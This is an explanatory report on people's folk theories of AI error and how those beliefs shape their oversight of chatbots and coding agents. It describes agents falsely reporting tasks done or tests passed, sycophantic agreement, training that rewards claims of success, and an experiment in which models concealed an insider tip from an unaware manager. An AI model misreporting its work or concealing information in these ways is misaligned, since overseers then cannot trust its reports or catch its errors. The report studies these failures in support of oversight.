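# What users believe about why AI models say false things, and how those beliefs affect oversight

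## What are folk theories of AI error, and what counts as effective oversight?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to produce new text. They power both chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and coding agents, which plan a programming task, edit files, run commands and report back with little step-by-step direction. These systems sometimes make false statements, such as an invented reference or an account of work that never happened, and users have to decide which statements to check. Few users know in detail how the systems work, so most rely on informal explanations of why a model gets things wrong, which researchers call folk theories. These theories matter for oversight because each one suggests when an error is likely and how to look for it.

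Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe a case from real development work in which a developer's server kept failing with errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer objected, and found that it discarded any block of setup instructions that began with a comment, as every block did. The edit was real, but the agent's claim that it solved the problem was false, and the developer discovered this only by restarting the server.

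Such reports are common. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled. A report that mentions testing can still be false. *AgentSWE* (2026), which examines how well coding agents build other agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, although it had never run the final version. A developer who reads that a task is done and the tests pass therefore still has to decide whether to check further, and where.

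The developer's beliefs about the agent affect that decision. A developer who thinks the model retrieves facts, as a search engine does, would attribute errors to bad or outdated sources and check which files and documents the agent consulted. One who thinks the model guesses, writing whatever is likely to come next, would care less about sources and would run the program to see if it works. One who thinks the model is trying to please would be most suspicious of reports of success, and might compare them with the command log or look for tests that the agent had weakened without saying so.

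In the database case, checking sources would probably have missed the fault, which lay in how the routine handled its instructions. Running the program exposed the failure at once. Reading the log could have shown whether any run supported the agent's claim, though it might not have located the bug. These pairings of beliefs and checks follow from the logic of each belief. Evidence is needed to establish whether people who hold a belief actually check in the matching way.

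### Folk theories and mental models

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (1986), the anthropologist Willett Kempton used "folk" to describe theories that a social group shares and that people pick up from everyday experience or from one another. He called them theories because they apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behavior. Kempton drew on psychologists who had studied how people think about physics. One of them, Michael McCloskey, found that people hold well-developed theories of motion that contradict Newton and resemble a physics popular in the fourteenth to sixteenth centuries. These theories survived physics courses because students reinterpreted the lessons to fit what they already believed.

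A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works, including where it is likely to fail. This term also comes from psychology. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces its move into computing, where researchers used it to describe how people understand networks and other technical systems. A folk theory offers an explanation, while a mental model can contain bare observations, such as that an agent often forgets to update the documentation. This distinction is useful, though many authors use the two terms interchangeably.

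Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) used both ideas to explain how users cope with algorithms they cannot inspect. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) extends this work to manipulative behavior by chatbots. Some of its participants accepted that a model has no inner states but still described its output in terms that implied care or disappointment. People can evidently hold more than one theory at a time, as Kempton suspected most Americans did about their heating.

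Home computer security is perhaps the closest precedent for AI oversight, because there too untrained people must guard against failures that are hard to see. Wash (2010), in *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, identified eight folk models among home users, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. Users relied on these models to choose security software, decide which expert advice to follow and justify ignoring other advice. A folk theory leads people to guard only against the failures it describes. For example, someone who pictures a hacker as a thief looking for valuable files has little reason to protect a computer that holds none. Yet attackers also take over ordinary home computers and link them into networks called botnets, which they use to attack third parties. Wash argues that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in users'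 models.

Kauer, Günther and colleagues repeated the study in Germany in *A Comparison of American and German Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2012) and found eleven models, eight of them similar to Wash's, so the pattern does not seem to be unique to the US. But most of the evidence is self-reported. Even in *Too Much Knowledge*, a later survey of the beliefs and precautions of a large representative sample of US internet users, Wash and Rader relied on respondents' own accounts of what they did.

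### Why a false theory can be useful

Kempton's study of thermostats shows how a mistaken explanation can serve people well. A thermostat turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and the furnace runs at a constant rate. Kempton called this the feedback theory. Many people instead hold what Kempton called the valve theory, in which a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster, as pressing a gas pedal speeds up a car. From a handful of small studies, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory.

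The valve theory is wrong about the mechanism, but several of its predictions are correct. It implies that people should turn the thermostat up when the weather gets colder, and in many houses they should, because drafts and uneven heating leave some rooms cold. It also implies that a higher setting burns more fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a warmer house loses more heat through its walls. People who hold the valve theory can therefore see why turning the thermostat down at night saves energy. The husband of one of Kempton's informants correctly understood the thermostat as a switch but had no theory of heat loss, so he wrongly insisted that reheating the house in the morning would use up whatever had been saved overnight.

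The valve theory has drawbacks too. It encourages constant fiddling with the dial, and it wastes fuel when someone sets the dial high and forgets about it. It is also hard to dislodge; three people told Kempton they had repeatedly failed to talk a spouse out of it. Something similar may happen with AI. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) describes users who fit contradictory evidence into their mental models, when it might otherwise have made them reconsider how reliable the tool is.

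Popular accounts of language models are also partly right and partly wrong. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, examines the slogan that they are "just autocomplete". The slogan reflects how developers first train these models, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), but it misdescribes a finished product that can also search, run programs and use the results. It might usefully make a developer wary of fluent explanations, but it might also lead them to overlook a log of what the agent actually ran. Lin adds that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's education. Researchers and policymakers hold folk theories too.

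### Trust, reliance and effective oversight

Much of the research on supervising machines concerns trust. *Trust in automation*, an influential 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about a system influence trust, and trust influences the intention to rely on the system. Reliance itself is behavior, and workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can make it differ from what the person intended. A developer who distrusts an agent may still accept its work late in the day because a proper check would take an hour.

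Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that many developers distrust the accuracy of AI assistants but adopt them anyway. They criticize software-engineering studies that treat a high acceptance rate for generated code as a measure of trust. By the same reasoning, a survey in which developers say they distrust AI assistants does not establish that they check the output.

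*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To avoid both, a person must tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. The review found only 22 studies that measured this with objective metrics. Twenty of those used novices, so the results may transfer poorly to experienced programmers.

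Trust is calibrated when it matches what a system can do. Lee and See link trust that exceeds a system's abilities to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Lee and See also ask whether trust is specific, meaning whether it tracks particular functions of a system or only the system as a whole. A developer might reasonably trust an agent to rename a variable throughout a project but doubt its claim that it fixed a bug. Another developer might have the right amount of trust on average but trust both kinds of claim equally. That developer would waste time checking the renaming and accept false claims that bugs were fixed.

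Oversight is broader than trust or reliance. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its risks call for action. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form is taking over when the system fails. Oversight can also mean detecting errors and deciding whether to override the system. The most demanding form is relying on the system selectively enough that the person and the system together outperform either alone. For someone supervising a coding agent, effective oversight means noticing when the work needs closer checking, then finding and fixing what is wrong with it.

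Effective oversight takes more than good beliefs about AI error. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out general conditions for an effective overseer, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements: causal power (being able to change the outcome), epistemic access (understanding what is going on), self-control (sticking to a course of action) and fitting intentions (wanting to prevent harm). A developer's theory of AI error mainly affects their understanding, so it helps little if they have no authority to hold back a release.

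### Sensitivity and response bias

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyzes how people detect errors using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. The theory distinguishes between a person's sensitivity, or how well they tell right output from wrong, and their response bias, or how readily they call any output wrong.

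A developer who rejects every report an agent writes will catch all the false ones, but will also reject all the accurate ones, without being able to tell them apart. A colleague who checks each report against the log may catch nearly as many false reports while approving most of the accurate ones. In a study that counted only the errors caught, the first developer would look slightly better, so researchers also have to count false alarms, the cases in which someone rejects accurate work.

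A strong bias toward rejection is sometimes sensible. If a missed error could destroy customers' data, it may be reasonable to accept many false alarms. But false alarms take time the developer could have spent on the reports that were wrong.

### Knowing why a model errs and knowing where

Accurate beliefs about AI error can be about its causes (for example, that training rewards a model for confident answers) or about which tasks and kinds of claim go wrong, and how often. Lee and See draw a related distinction between information about a system's process (how it operates) and its performance (what it does and how reliably).

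People can understand why a system behaves as it does without being able to predict what it will do, and vice versa. Kempton's valve theorists were wrong about the cause but often right about what would happen, while the husband who opposed lowering the heat at night was right about the cause but wrong about what would happen. Likewise, a developer may know exactly how engineers train a language model but not know which sentences in a work report to check. Another may believe that the agent "lies" to avoid blame, a doubtful explanation, yet have learned from experience to test every claim that a bug is fixed, which would have caught the database fault.

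Knowledge of where errors fall depends on which errors people have noticed. Yang and colleagues classified only claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong, and 69% of these overstated success. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, likewise counts only problems to which the developer visibly objected. Both studies miss errors that nobody spotted, which may be of a different kind. A record of past errors may also go out of date when a company replaces the model.

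Understanding causes could help here, because it lets a person reason about situations that no one has yet recorded. Kempton makes a similar point in favor of the feedback theory. People who hold it can correct their mistakes by adding to what they know, for instance a theory of heat loss, whereas people who hold the valve theory need makeshift fixes or a new theory.

The central question is whether blanket distrust or failure-mode knowledge makes people better supervisors of AI. Blanket distrust means treating all AI output as equally suspect, whatever the task or kind of claim. Failure-mode knowledge means having accurate beliefs about which errors a given system makes, where and how often. Distrust should change a person's response bias, and it might also improve their sensitivity by making them read more closely. Knowledge should improve sensitivity, but a person with a good list of known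 failures might overlook one that is not on it.

An older experiment also suggests that suspicious people are not necessarily the most vigilant. Lee and See report that in this 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The experiment measured a general attitude and the detection of failures in the same people, which is rare in research on AI. Most studies of beliefs about AI models rely on what users say about themselves, and most studies of error detection don't ask participants what they believe.

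## What kinds of false statements do models make, and why?

Researchers usually use "hallucination" to mean fluent model output that is false or unsupported, whatever its cause. The causes differ, and each makes errors more likely in different situations. A model may invent a fact it never learned, agree with a user who is wrong, or report that a job is done when it isn't. A folk theory that explains one of these errors may predict the others poorly.

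### Invented facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They explain such errors in two parts, one for each main stage of training.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage, pretraining on a large collection of text, would produce errors even if every statement in the collection were true. Their proof compares writing with a simpler task, which is sorting a list made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of plausible errors. A language model can sort this list because it assigns a probability to every statement, and any statement above a set threshold can count as valid. The proof shows that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts.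 Two corrections weaken this bound, but both are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining.

A model can learn to tell good spelling from bad because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones and will often write a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the training text.

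This floor applies only to models fresh from pretraining. Post-training can then teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They attribute the guessing that remains after post-training largely to the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give credit only for a correct answer, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance, even if it is a random guess at someone's birthday, which earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

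A penalty for wrong answers can make guessing worse than saying "I don't know". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the examiner chooses. A model with probability p of being right can then expect p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which simplifies to (p − t)/(1 − t). Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only when p is greater than t.

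If t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same average score. If there were no penalty for mistakes, the model should answer in all three cases.

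*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini answered almost everything and had an error rate of more than three quarters. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. The researchers also gave four leading models from 2025 the same questions and stated the scoring rule in each one. The models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

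In the same study, a simple safeguard made each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. It reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing. The evidence that these tests cause models to guess is less direct, because the experiments compare prompts and scoring rules, not models trained under different rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the argument, similarly says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage guessing.

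The theory that models guess is close to the truth about obscure facts, but it doesn't cover every factual error. Models can also repeat falsehoods from their training text, as someone who thinks of them as search engines would expect. And they can handle a task badly for technical reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The task is hard partly because models process text in chunks of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

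### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A sycophantic model might praise a weak plan or abandon a correct answer because the user objected to it.

The usual explanation is that models are trained on human approval. During post-training, developers ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. Kalai and colleagues note that this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, reduces some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters cannot check everything, and they may prefer an answer that shares their opinion or sounds confident to a correct one that does neither. To the extent that raters reward agreement, the model learns to agree whether or not the user is right, and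 it doesn't need to want anything from the user to learn this.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) treat sycophancy as a real danger because a chatbot that validates everything may reinforce delusions in vulnerable users. They also consider it fairly tractable, since developers can measure it from a model's behavior and adjust post-training to reduce it.

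Training a model to win approval can also distort what it writes about its own work. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier examples. In SALMON, an assistant began adding notes that its own answers were helpful or perfect, so the developers added a rule against judging its own performance. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to simulate software environments learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions. Its scores from an automated judge went up, but its accuracy did not. These are single cases with particular judges, and the effect may be weaker with others. Still, they suggest that users who say a model "tries to please" are describing a real effect of training, even if "tries" overstates what happens inside the model.

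Guessing should produce errors about facts that the training text barely covered, such as an obscure person's birthday. Sycophancy should produce errors when the user has shown which answer they want, even about well-known facts.

### False reports of finished work

Coding agents also make false statements about what they did and achieved. The scoring argument plausibly applies to these statements too. SWE-bench, a widely used test of whether agents can repair software, is one of the nine benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. An agent that reports it could not fix the bug scores the same as one that delivers a broken repair.

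To find out what these false reports look like, Yang and colleagues compared each of the challenged and admitted claims in their collection with the agent's records and sorted 339 of them into four categories.

| Type of claim | Share of 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent reported that a plugin should start normally after testing it only with a simulated client. It hung on the user's next attempt. |
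| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a loss of sound, although nothing it had observed singled that component out. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had covered an older version. |

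The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to more than one category. Among the misreported observations, 13 claims (3.8% of the total) misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. In these cases, then, the agent rarely invented work outright. Far more often it overstated work it had actually done. In 110 claims it declared a job complete although a required part was missing. In 71 it promised behavior that failed under some condition the task included, and in 56 it treated an intermediate step as proof of the final result.

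An agent can falsely report that a task is done after completing most of the steps. In one case, a user wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. The pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork, a separate copy of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, and reported "Done". But it had pushed the result to a shared server instead of the fork, so the pull request was not updated.

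The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent looked up which branch the pull request followed and pushed to a branch of that name, but nothing changed. It then found that it had been pushing to the main project instead of the contributor's fork. It connected to the fork, pushed the changes there and confirmed that the pull request was ready to merge. The agent really had made the edits, run the tests and pushed the first time. Looking at the pull request was enough to expose the mistake, but running more tests would not have been, because they checked the code and not where the agent had sent it.

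Fixing such problems took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent activity (median 5.6 minutes). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a random sample of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction may have been with the broken software more than with the report.

### What admitted cases can hide

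The sample includes only false claims that users challenged and agents admitted, which could skew these percentages. Users often discover overstated success when they try the feature and it fails. A wrong explanation of why a fix worked might never cause visible trouble, so the true share of faulty explanations could be higher than 12.4%. The sample also leaves out cases in which the agent stuck to a false claim.

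Conversely, a sycophantic agent might confess to an error it never made because the user seemed displeased. Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the records, which helped keep false confessions out of their categories. They left 56 claims unclassified because the records were inconclusive, so their method favors well-documented work.

The 37% figure for unfaithful reports comes from a second sample, which did not depend on user complaints. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept the 435 that described work. One researcher compared every report with the preceding records, and another verified the result. They found unfaithful claims in 162 reports (37.24%). Of these, 62 contained one such claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more.

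In this figure, "unfaithful" covers claims that went beyond the evidence as well as false ones, so some of them may have been correct. However, the researchers could not resolve every claim, so the true share may be higher. The sessions came from developers who worked in public repositories and agreed to be logged, and Yang and colleagues do not offer the figure as an estimate for coding agents in general. Still, it shows that unfaithful reports are common in at least one body of real work, including reports that nobody questioned.

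Controlled tests support the same conclusion. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents had to build other agents from a written description and could test them on two sample cases. Some of the agents they built from scratch scored 90 or more out of 100 on the samples. Those same agents averaged 9.9 on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the description that the samples left out. A report that the agents passed the samples would have been accurate, but a user who concluded from it that the agents worked would have been badly misled.

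### Where errors now concentrate

Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions. A language model picked out the episodes in which developers objected, and people checked samples of the results. Among 16,118 episodes, 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its own work. Breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not.

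Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of such episodes per user message fell. The share involving inaccurate self-reports rose, while the shares involving faulty code and wrong diagnoses of the project declined. Because the overall rate fell, the larger share does not necessarily mean that agents misreported their work more often. Inaccurate self-reports also made up a larger share of episodes in command-line tools (26.66%), where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, than in code editors (20.36%). Command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, which would by itself raise the overall share. Within each type of tool, the share still rose, but the trend was not statistically significant.

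Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and claims of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. That would explain why code improved faster than reports about it, but the study did not test this. The logs did not show what caused nearly half of the inaccurate self-reports. The study also does not independently support the categories in the table above, because Yang and colleagues drew their challenged cases from its list of inaccurate self-reports.

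Outside coding, the best models' errors have become rarer and less predictable. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then grouped the questions into families of four close variants and counted a family as solved only if a model answered all four correctly on every try. The same five models solved 85.8% of the families on average.

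Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each of four independent tries has only an 89% chance of succeeding on all four. But the result still matters for anyone who supervises a model, because a correct answer today is weaker evidence that the model will answer a similar question correctly tomorrow than most people would assume with a human colleague.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also shows consistent weaknesses. A developer who asks an agent to confirm from a screenshot that a page looks right may therefore be relying on one of its weaker abilities. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it in at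 least one of four attempts, and they favored failures that would strike people as absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it cannot show how often users encounter them, so the 73% describes only this exam.

### Are these statements lies?

Lying, in the ordinary sense, means stating something one believes to be false, usually to mislead. Whether any model output is a lie in this sense depends on what happens inside the model, and researchers disagree about how much they can tell about that.

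The case for the word begins with evidence that models contain information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its answer was accurate. If so, at least some false statements come from a model whose internal activity in some sense marks them as doubtful. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* goes further, claiming that researchers who look inside a model while it hallucinates see activity in features, or internal patterns, that they associate with deception. The post names no study for this claim.

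Stronger evidence comes from a skeptic's experiment. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, the role of an automated trader that had received a secret tip about a merger. Each model was then asked whether the trader had received non-public information before the announcement. The manager who would read the answer already knew about the tip in one version but not in the other. Nothing else was at stake. When the question was framed positively, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 59 percentage points higher if the manager was unaware of it, and Qwen's was 25 points higher. An ordinary mistake should not depend on what the manager knows. However, the differences shrank to 8 points and 1 point when the question was framed negatively, and a follow-up on how the prompt described the manager's beliefs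 was inconclusive.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind counter that misleading behavior can arise without any intent to mislead. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden, might be manipulating its owner's beliefs, or it might simply have learned that whining opens doors. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to vary what the owner believes and see whether the dog adapts. Smith and colleagues want similar tests for models, but see two obstacles. A model in a fictional scenario may be playing a character, as Shkolnikov's trader arguably was. A prompt can also apparently change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its answer elsewhere may still be honest in context.

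To validate a detector that looks for internal signs of deception, researchers need examples they know to be lies, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them. Without such examples, researchers could mistake a feature that responds to stories about deceit, or to uncertain statements, for a sign of lying. Smith and colleagues cite early signs that some models can scheme, and they do not claim that models are incapable of deception.

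Models usually choose each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so they can give an answer that they rated as less likely. In one of Shkolnikov's experiments on belief and preference, a model read a log and answered a yes-or-no question about it. When the settings made a false answer possible, about one response in five was false, and some of these came from a model that had favored the true answer. In another experiment, Shkolnikov told models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten, because they had not made a choice before the question. When the prompt assigned them a secret choice, they recalled it almost perfectly. Models can therefore keep a secret, but a model's later account of what it "had in mind" does not show that it had anything in mind. Likewise, a coding agent's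 apology for having lied about its tests does not show that it meant to deceive.

The Astral Codex Ten post was originally going to call hallucinations lies, but it calls them "guesses" because the model has no better answer to give. This is persuasive when a model can't recall a birthday. It fits agents' reports on their work less well, because the agent could often have found better information. In the pull-request case, the agent could have looked up the right destination before reporting success, and it did look it up once the user objected. But a failure to check would explain the false report as well as an intent to mislead would, and we can't tell from the records which it was.

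This distinction affects where a supervisor should look for errors. If agents overstate success because they did not check their work, their errors should cluster around steps with no check in the log, and a developer can search for those steps. If an agent's reports depended on what it had inferred about the reader's knowledge, as the trading experiment suggests is possible, errors would be most likely in the parts of the work that the developer was least able to see.

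## What do users and developers believe about why models say false things?

Many users have no settled explanation for a model's false statements. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people who had noticed misleading answers from ChatGPT, and only six suggested a cause. The others found the errors strange but didn't know how to interpret them.

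Users who have a theory often piece it together from several sources. Li, Kim and Lou (*Into the black box*, Big Data & Society, 2026) analyzed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. The participants interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use and compared chatbots to familiar objects. Their theories covered where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what to expect from it. Li, Kim and Lou conclude that these theories shape how people use chatbots, but their evidence is what participants said in a group, which may differ from what they do alone.

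People can also know that a failure happens without knowing what causes it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the US about scenarios based on publicly reported incidents. Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a model's output, such as hallucination, but often unaware of failures that began with developers' choices, such as how a company collects its data.

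### What computer engineering students believe

For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 senior computer engineering students three open questions in the fall of 2025: what hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them, and whether they knew why models hallucinate. The students' courses involved using language models for tasks such as writing and debugging code. One researcher sorted the answers into categories. The other reviewed each decision and agreed with 87% to 93% of them, and the two settled the rest by discussion.

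Fifty-two students offered a cause, although nine of them said they were unsure. Shoufan and Esmaeil found four main mental models in the answers:

- **Search engine:** the model looks up stored information and makes something up when it finds nothing.
- **Pattern detection:** the model chooses likely words from patterns in its training text, whether or not the result is true.
- **Ungrounded cognition:** the model doesn't understand what it is saying, so it can't tell true from false.
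- **Prompt constraint:** the user's request was vague or incomplete, so the model filled the gaps with assumptions.

Most students pointed to the way models generate text, and more than 40% of the comments on that theme mentioned statistical prediction. But some students held the database view even in the final year of a computer engineering degree. One wrote that models "check their dataset for the closest piece of data". Shoufan and Esmaeil do not report how many students held each view, and a student could give several causes.

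The database view is also hard to distinguish from a more accurate one. Twenty comments blamed the training data, and half of those blamed gaps in it. Shoufan and Esmaeil suggest that such answers may come from thinking of the model as a search engine. But Kalai and colleagues showed that a pretrained model does make more errors about facts that its training text rarely mentions. A student who blames a gap is therefore wrong only if they think the model normally retrieves a record and invents an answer when the record is missing. The model generates right and wrong answers in the same way.

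Some of the students' better explanations may have come from other sources. The students answered online, under their own names, and were free to look things up; one mentioned "doing some research". A student can repeat that models predict the next word without thinking of it when reading a model's answer.

The students made 96 usable comments about detecting false answers. Slightly more than half of the comments described judging an answer intuitively, because it seemed illogical, too general or too long, or because it lacked sources. The other 46% of comments mentioned some form of verification. Of these verification comments, 70% described cross-checking, for example against lecture slides or a textbook, or by running the code. The remaining 30% described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask for a source or ask how confident it was.

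Shoufan and Esmaeil see a contradiction between some students' warnings that a model can be convincingly wrong and the fact that most comments on detection relied on the answer looking wrong. They did not measure how accurately students detected errors, so the study cannot show that those who trusted their intuition did worse. It also reports beliefs and detection methods separately, so it does not show whether the students who held the database view were the ones who checked sources.

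Students could only give examples of errors they had noticed. Nearly a quarter of the 87 comments on specific problems concerned wrong or nonexistent references, which anyone can look up. Flawed reasoning takes expertise to spot, so it probably went unreported more often. Users who base their theories on the kinds of errors they have caught will tend to explain those kinds best.

### Theories about how the model works

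The search-engine theory is partly right. A model's answers do depend on its training text, and many current products also search the web. Some of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees likewise described ChatGPT as a tool that mines or scrapes the internet. The theory reasonably predicts errors about obscure or recent topics, but it also implies that a complete database would end errors and that any reference in an answer must come from a real source. Lin explains that training leaves a model with a compressed, imperfect version of its text. A model can reproduce some passages word for word, but most of its output recombines patterns from many sources. The theory is least useful for an agent's report on its own work, because no outside source contains the answer.

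The theory that a model predicts plausible words is right about the basic step by which the model writes. It explains why false statements are as fluent as true ones, and why errors are likely wherever many answers sound equally likely, as with birthdays. Several students added that the model has to answer whether it knows or not, which is close to the argument that tests reward guessing. But a model also predicts words when it is right, so users can't use the theory to tell which sentence to doubt.

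Knowing only that models predict words can also lead people to ignore the rest of the system. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an older language model, Codex, to genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Someone who knows only that all of these systems predict words will miss this large difference in how often they are wrong.

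Other users say that the model understands nothing. This belief is a useful warning against treating eloquence as a sign of knowledge. Lin agrees that models lack human-like understanding, but argues that current models have functional understanding in many areas, meaning they can use information appropriately across tasks. Shoufan and Esmaeil go further, claiming that models cannot recognize uncertainty at all. That is hard to reconcile with Kalai and colleagues' finding that models abstain more often when wrong answers are penalized more heavily. Taken literally, the belief that models understand nothing predicts errors everywhere, so it encourages blanket distrust and gives developers no reason to check one claim before another.

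### Blaming the prompt or the code

People who blame the prompt expect errors after vague requests and good answers after careful ones. They are partly right, since a model may fill in missing information with assumptions. In interviews by Zhan and colleagues, four people said ChatGPT's answers improved after they corrected it, and all four had given it explicit instructions. Five others saw no improvement.

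A careful prompt can still produce a false answer. DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays even when told to answer only if it knew. The belief that bad prompts cause errors also shifts blame from the system to the user. One interviewee, a chef, said there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and blamed their own lack of knowledge. Someone who thinks this way may respond to an error by rewording the request, without asking how to check the next answer.

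A few students thought that hallucinations came from a bug in the program's code. Chatbots and coding agents do contain ordinary software that can fail. If a model ignores an attached file, for instance, the product may never have passed the file on. But an invented fact usually comes from a model working as its training shaped it, with no faulty line of code to repair. The bug theory would also suggest that the same question produces the same error until someone fixes it, which doesn't fit DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays.

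### Wanting to please and wanting to deceive

One student complained that when you offer a wrong solution, the model adopts it because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". This describes sycophancy well, apart from the wish it attributes to the model. The student's theory predicts errors that match what the user has said or seems to hope for, so it gives users good reason to distrust a model's agreement. Shoufan and Esmaeil point out that when a model apologizes and changes its answer, the user can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or given in. The student's theory is less useful for explaining errors on questions where the user has shown no preference.

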